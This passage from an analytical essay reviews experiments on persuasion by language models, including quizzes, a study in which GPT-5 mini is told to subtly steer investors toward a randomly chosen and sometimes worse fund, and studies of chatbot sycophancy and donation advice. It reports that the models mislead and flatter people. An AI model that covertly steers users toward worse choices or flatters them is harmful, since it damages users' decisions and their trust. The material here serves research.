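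A follow-up with 559 people suggests that confident wording is even less important, because DeepSeek v3 used it more often than Claude but persuaded less. On the questions that both studies shared, overall compliance was 62.6 percent with DeepSeek and 59.3 percent with the human persuaders of the first study, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the humans when promoting wrong answers, with compliance of 34.7 percent compared with 28.2 percent. The comparison between DeepSeek and humans is weaker than the one between Claude and humans because quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

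Respect for AI doesn't seem to explain Claude's lead either. About half of the people with a human partner believed they were talking to an AI, and they complied as much as the rest.

### Two funds, one of them strictly worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice that looks like a matter of taste but has a right answer. In each of six periods, an investor puts the same amount $x$, between 15 and 100 units, into an index fund. Fund A takes 2 units from every payment and 9 percent of the final value. Fund B takes 6 units and 3 percent. If $G$ is the growth of the market over all six periods, the investor ends up with

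$$\text{A: }(x-2)\times 0.91\times G\qquad\qquad\text{B: }(x-6)\times 0.97\times G$$

Both funds track the same index, so $G$ is the same for both, and market performance doesn't affect which fund is better for a given investment. An investor who pays in 45 units gets 39.1 times $G$ from A and 37.8 times $G$ from B. One who pays in 100 units gets 89.2 times $G$ from A and 91.2 times $G$ from B. The funds return the same amount when the investment is about 66.7 units. Investors fixed their amount before seeing the exact fees, so advice could affect only the choice of fund.

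The adviser was GPT-5 mini, which knew the investor's amount and both sets of fees. When Greubel and colleagues asked it a neutral question about the same problem, it identified the better fund 99 percent of the time. In the experiment, it promoted a randomly chosen fund. It was instructed to steer investors subtly, keep its answers short, and give calculations only on request. The limit on calculations discouraged the argument that investors could check most easily, since two multiplications show which fund is better.

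| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on the draw.

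Following bad advice cost investors little, however. At the market's expected growth, the worse fund cost them about 6 pence if they paid in the full 100 units, and at most about 9 pence whatever amount they paid in. Those who found the comparison tedious therefore had little reason to make it. People might check more carefully if they stood to lose 2 or 3 percent of a real pension.

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice triggered it or how large it was. This disclosure had no detectable effect. The difference in good choices between the two directions was 54.8 points with the bank's chatbot and 52.8 with the neutral one. The margin of error on the comparison is about 9 points, so the disclosure could have reduced the difference modestly,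 but not by a large amount.

The disclosure may also have been too vague to lower people's trust in the chatbot. A bonus that "depends on your choice" could be a reward for good advice, and an investor who read it that way had no reason to be more suspicious. The language models that judged paid advisers in vignettes were told that the payment was for making the recommendation. A fairer test would tell investors that the bank earns a bonus if they pick fund A. They could then discount a recommendation of A and treat a recommendation of B as a sign that B is better.

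### Human advisers

Lay advisers, who earned the same £2.50 for a successful recommendation, shifted investors' choices by 31 points between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one, compared with 53 to 55 points for the chatbot. Professionals came closer, at 44 points. When they promoted the worse fund, their results were statistically indistinguishable from the chatbot's, though only 200 investors met a professional. Much of the gap between people and the chatbot may therefore come from differences in knowledge of the subject. Lay advisers had to work out an argument about fees that more than a third of investors got wrong on their own.

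Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without knowing who the adviser was. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbot's lead from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini was rating its own writing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. The ratings show that a model can recognise text that tends to persuade people, but not what makes that text persuasive, and the measurable differences in argument and style explained almost nothing.

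### What random advice did on balance

Because each direction was equally likely to be drawn, averaging the two gives the effect of an adviser whose side the receiver doesn't know. The last column of the table below gives the share of misleading advisers at which the advice stops helping on average.

| Adviser | Accuracy alone | Average with advice | Net effect (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
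| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (quiz) | 70.2% | 68.8% | −1.4 | 45% |
| Human persuaders (quiz) | 70.2% | 70.2% | 0.0 | 50% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up quiz) | 75.3% | 70.7% | −4.6 | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini, neutral (funds) | 63.7% | 60.8% | −2.9 | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini, bank (funds) | 63.7% | 62.6% | −1.1 | 48% |
| Lay person (funds) | 63.7% | 64.5% | +0.8 | 52% |
| Professional (funds) | 63.7% | 60.3% | −3.4 | 42% |

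The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points for the quizzes and 6 to 8 for the funds, so only DeepSeek's loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. In the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, models that received suggestions from GPT-5 broke even at about 33 percent. People were therefore no more easily misled than models, as far as one can compare such different tasks.

The advice influenced people even though its net effect was near zero. Accuracy differed between the two directions by 27 points with Claude and by 53 with the neutral chatbot. It would not have differed for a receiver who knew about the draw and had only the recommendation to go on.

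Yet this much influence could have lowered the quiz takers' scores more than it did. If they had adopted Claude's answer on a random 27 percent of the questions and relied on themselves for the rest, the difference between the directions would also have been 27 points. Since Claude's side was right half the time, they would have lost 0.27 × (70.2 − 50), or about 5.5 points, on average, compared with the 1.4 they actually lost.

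Participants may have followed Claude mostly where they would otherwise have guessed. This would not change their accuracy on average, though it would look like credulity in the compliance figures. Alternatively, Claude's arguments may have been better when they were true, so they carried some information. The results for easy questions slightly favour the first explanation. Without the twelve questions that almost everyone could answer alone, Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 10.9 when misleading, a net gain of 2.2. The overall loss therefore came from the easy questions, where accuracy was already so high that a truthful persuader could barely raise it but a misleading one could lower it a lot.

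*Confirmation bias* (2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. People in that experiment gave the correct answer a probability of 0.52 before talking to a language model and 0.75 afterwards. They moved towards the model's guess whether it was right or wrong, but further when it was right. Starting from 50 percent, a typical shift would take someone to 82 percent in favour of a right guess and 69 percent in favour of a wrong one. But people in the condition with arguments didn't gain significantly more than the others, so people may have used something besides the arguments, such as their own half-remembered knowledge, to tell good guesses from bad. Asking quiz takers for an answer and a confidence rating before each chat would show whether they gave up guesses or firm beliefs, which would help to separate the explanations.

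In the fund experiment, the average of −3 combines two large, opposite effects. The next table groups investors by which fund was better for the amount they had chosen, and shows how many chose the better fund with and without the neutral chatbot.

| Better fund | No advice | Chatbot promoted the better fund | Chatbot promoted the worse fund | Average with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (paid in up to 66 units) | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 45.1% |
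| B (paid in 67 or more) | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 71.7% |

Random advice moved both groups' accuracy towards 50 percent. It raised accuracy by 17 points among investors who would mostly have chosen wrongly and lowered it by 16 points among those who would mostly have chosen well. The first group gained because they would have been wrong 72 percent of the time, whereas random advice is wrong half the time.

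Greubel and colleagues conclude that biased advice can mislead even investors who make sound choices on their own. These investors were partly lucky, though. Without advice, 88 percent of them correctly chose fund B, but so did 72 percent of the investors for whom B was the wrong choice. Most people in both groups probably followed a rule of thumb and chose the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues also suggest. The chatbot often talked people out of this rule of thumb, which is easier than talking them out of a calculation they have done and understood.

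### What the receivers knew about the draw

The benchmark at the start of this section assumes that the receiver knows about the coin toss, but none of these participants did. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers only that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Their prompt to Claude overstated what the quiz takers knew, describing them as aware that the persuader might be aiming at either answer. The investors with the neutral chatbot had no warning that it was promoting a particular fund, and those in the bank version knew only that there was a bonus.

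Following the advice can be sensible for someone who expects most advisers to be honest. If a receiver believes that a share $q$ of advisers recommend the right option and the rest recommend the wrong one, a recommendation multiplies the odds that the recommended option is right by $q/(1-q)$. With $q=0.8$, the receiver should switch unless they are more than 80 percent sure of the other answer. Outside the laboratory, chatbots answer trivia questions correctly far more than 80 percent of the time. The quiz takers may have expected the same of Claude at first and revised that expectation when they caught it recommending wrong answers, which would explain both the high compliance at the start and the decline.

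The experiments show that people followed advice that was worth nothing on average, but not that they reasoned badly from what they knew. Ignorance of the rules can't fully explain human credulity, since the students in Cai and Wang's game knew the sender's bias exactly and still trusted too much. For advice from language models, the experiments don't separate the effect of ignorance from that of poor reasoning.

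*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a design that could separate justified trust in an adviser from other sources of influence. Participants first complete four introductory trials and see the correct answer after each. Their adviser, a person or a language model, argues for the right answer either every time or half the time. Someone who has seen an adviser argue for the wrong answer in two of the four trials has good reason to disregard its next recommendation, so any remaining influence must come from its arguments or from misplaced trust. Participants know the adviser only as "an advisor", so they can't be swayed by a label identifying it as a person or an AI. Telling quiz takers that a coin flip decides the persuader's side would be a simpler version of the same test.

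### A flattering adviser with no side of its own

*Sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and back whatever they already think, is a more common worry than chatbots with secret assignments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether such advice pushes people further in the direction they were leaning. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, giving to a stranger, estimating a tax bill and playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, whose prompt imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot.

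The chatbot was sycophantic. Sixty-two percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than critical in all 30 tasks. But the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. The two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the chat reduced this difference by 0.22. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom predicted that the difference would grow.

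In a third condition, the prompt also asked the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning. The supporting share rose to 77 percent, and the difference between the groups was then about the same as without a chat. This condition helps to rule out several explanations:

- If people reacted against obvious flattery, more flattery should have brought the groups even closer together, and it did the opposite.
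- If people moved simply because the chat gave them time to think, both chatbots should have had the same effect.
- If the chat just made choices more random, it should not have improved them, but in tasks with a correct answer the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann therefore think the ordinary chatbot brought up enough neglected considerations to outweigh its flattery. They also suggest that people may discount agreement from a chatbot, as an employer discounts top grades from a school that gives them to everyone.

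In cheap-talk theory, a calibrated receiver would fully discount an adviser that backs every leaning, because it tells clients only what they have just told it. The difference between the groups would then stay the same, which is close to what happened with the more flattering chatbot. But a credulous receiver could produce the same result if the flattery pushed them one way and the remaining information pushed them the other. Participants' confidence helps to distinguish these explanations. They became more certain of their choices with the more flattering chatbot than with the ordinary one, although it tended to improve their accuracy less. A receiver who fully discounted empty agreement wouldn't have gained confidence from it, so people seem to have discounted some of the flattery at most.

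### Advice that people liked

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers on a question with no right answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, they talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant, or nobody. The advisers had no assigned side and no stake in the decision. Participants were told which kind of adviser they had, but only 64 percent of those with a human partner believed their partner was human.

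Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. ChatGPT also flattered more, affirming the participant's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the humans. Both almost never challenged participants openly. Yet average donations were £25.8 with ChatGPT, £28.3 with a human and £30.4 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

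Maier and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended almost the same amounts, on average £36.7 and £35.9, though ChatGPT named a figure in 64 percent of conversations and the humans in 33 percent. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it lowered its recommendations to amounts people were willing to consider. A sender's stated preference in an isolated prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what it recommends to someone with their own view.

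Similar recommendations can explain why the two groups with advisers donated similar amounts, but not why neither gave more than people without advice, whose average donation was below the amounts the advisers recommended. Affirmation from the advisers may be part of the reason. Participants with an adviser first stated a preliminary amount, which strongly predicted their final donation, and they would have had little reason to change it if the adviser approved.

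The "no effect" result is also imprecise, because the estimated difference between ChatGPT and no advice has a margin of error of nearly £6. ChatGPT probably did not raise donations by more than about £1, but it could have lowered them by as much as £10, a third of what people gave without advice.

This finding doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, because the two experiments measured different things. In the 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot lowered choices by 0.11 standard deviations among people who leaned towards a high number and raised them by 0.10 among those who leaned towards a low one, so the average barely moved. If ChatGPT had made generous donors a little less generous and stingy ones a little more generous, average donations would also have stayed the same. The preliminary amounts would show whether that happened more with ChatGPT than with human advisers. They can't be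 used for a comparison with no advice, because the third group didn't state any.

Ratings are also a weak guide to influence in the fund experiment. Investors with the neutral chatbot rated its advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The ratings differed by only 0.33 despite a 53-point difference in good choices.

### Which difference matters

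Chatbots assigned a side changed people's choices a great deal, while the effects of other chatbots were modest or undetectable. The assignment is the obvious explanation, and the fund experiment supports it as the cause of the harm to investors. When asked neutrally, the same model, GPT-5 mini, almost always identified the better fund. If investors had followed a neutral recommendation as readily as they followed a promotion of the better fund, nearly nine in ten would have chosen that fund.

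But the experiments differ in the kind of question as well as in the adviser's assignment. Quiz takers and investors often had no firm opinion to give up, whereas people usually have some idea of how much of £97 they want to keep. The fees also settle which fund to choose, but an adviser knows no comparable fact that settles how much to donate. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depend on preferences, which suggests that the kind of question matters less than one might expect, at least when the adviser has no assignment.

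The donation experiment could test this by randomly assigning ChatGPT to argue for giving more or for giving less. A large difference in donations between the two groups would mean that people's views about giving are as easy to change as their choice of fund, and that donations didn't change in the original experiment because no one had tried to change them. A small difference would mean that people resist persuasion when they have a settled preference, but not when they are relying on a half-remembered fact.
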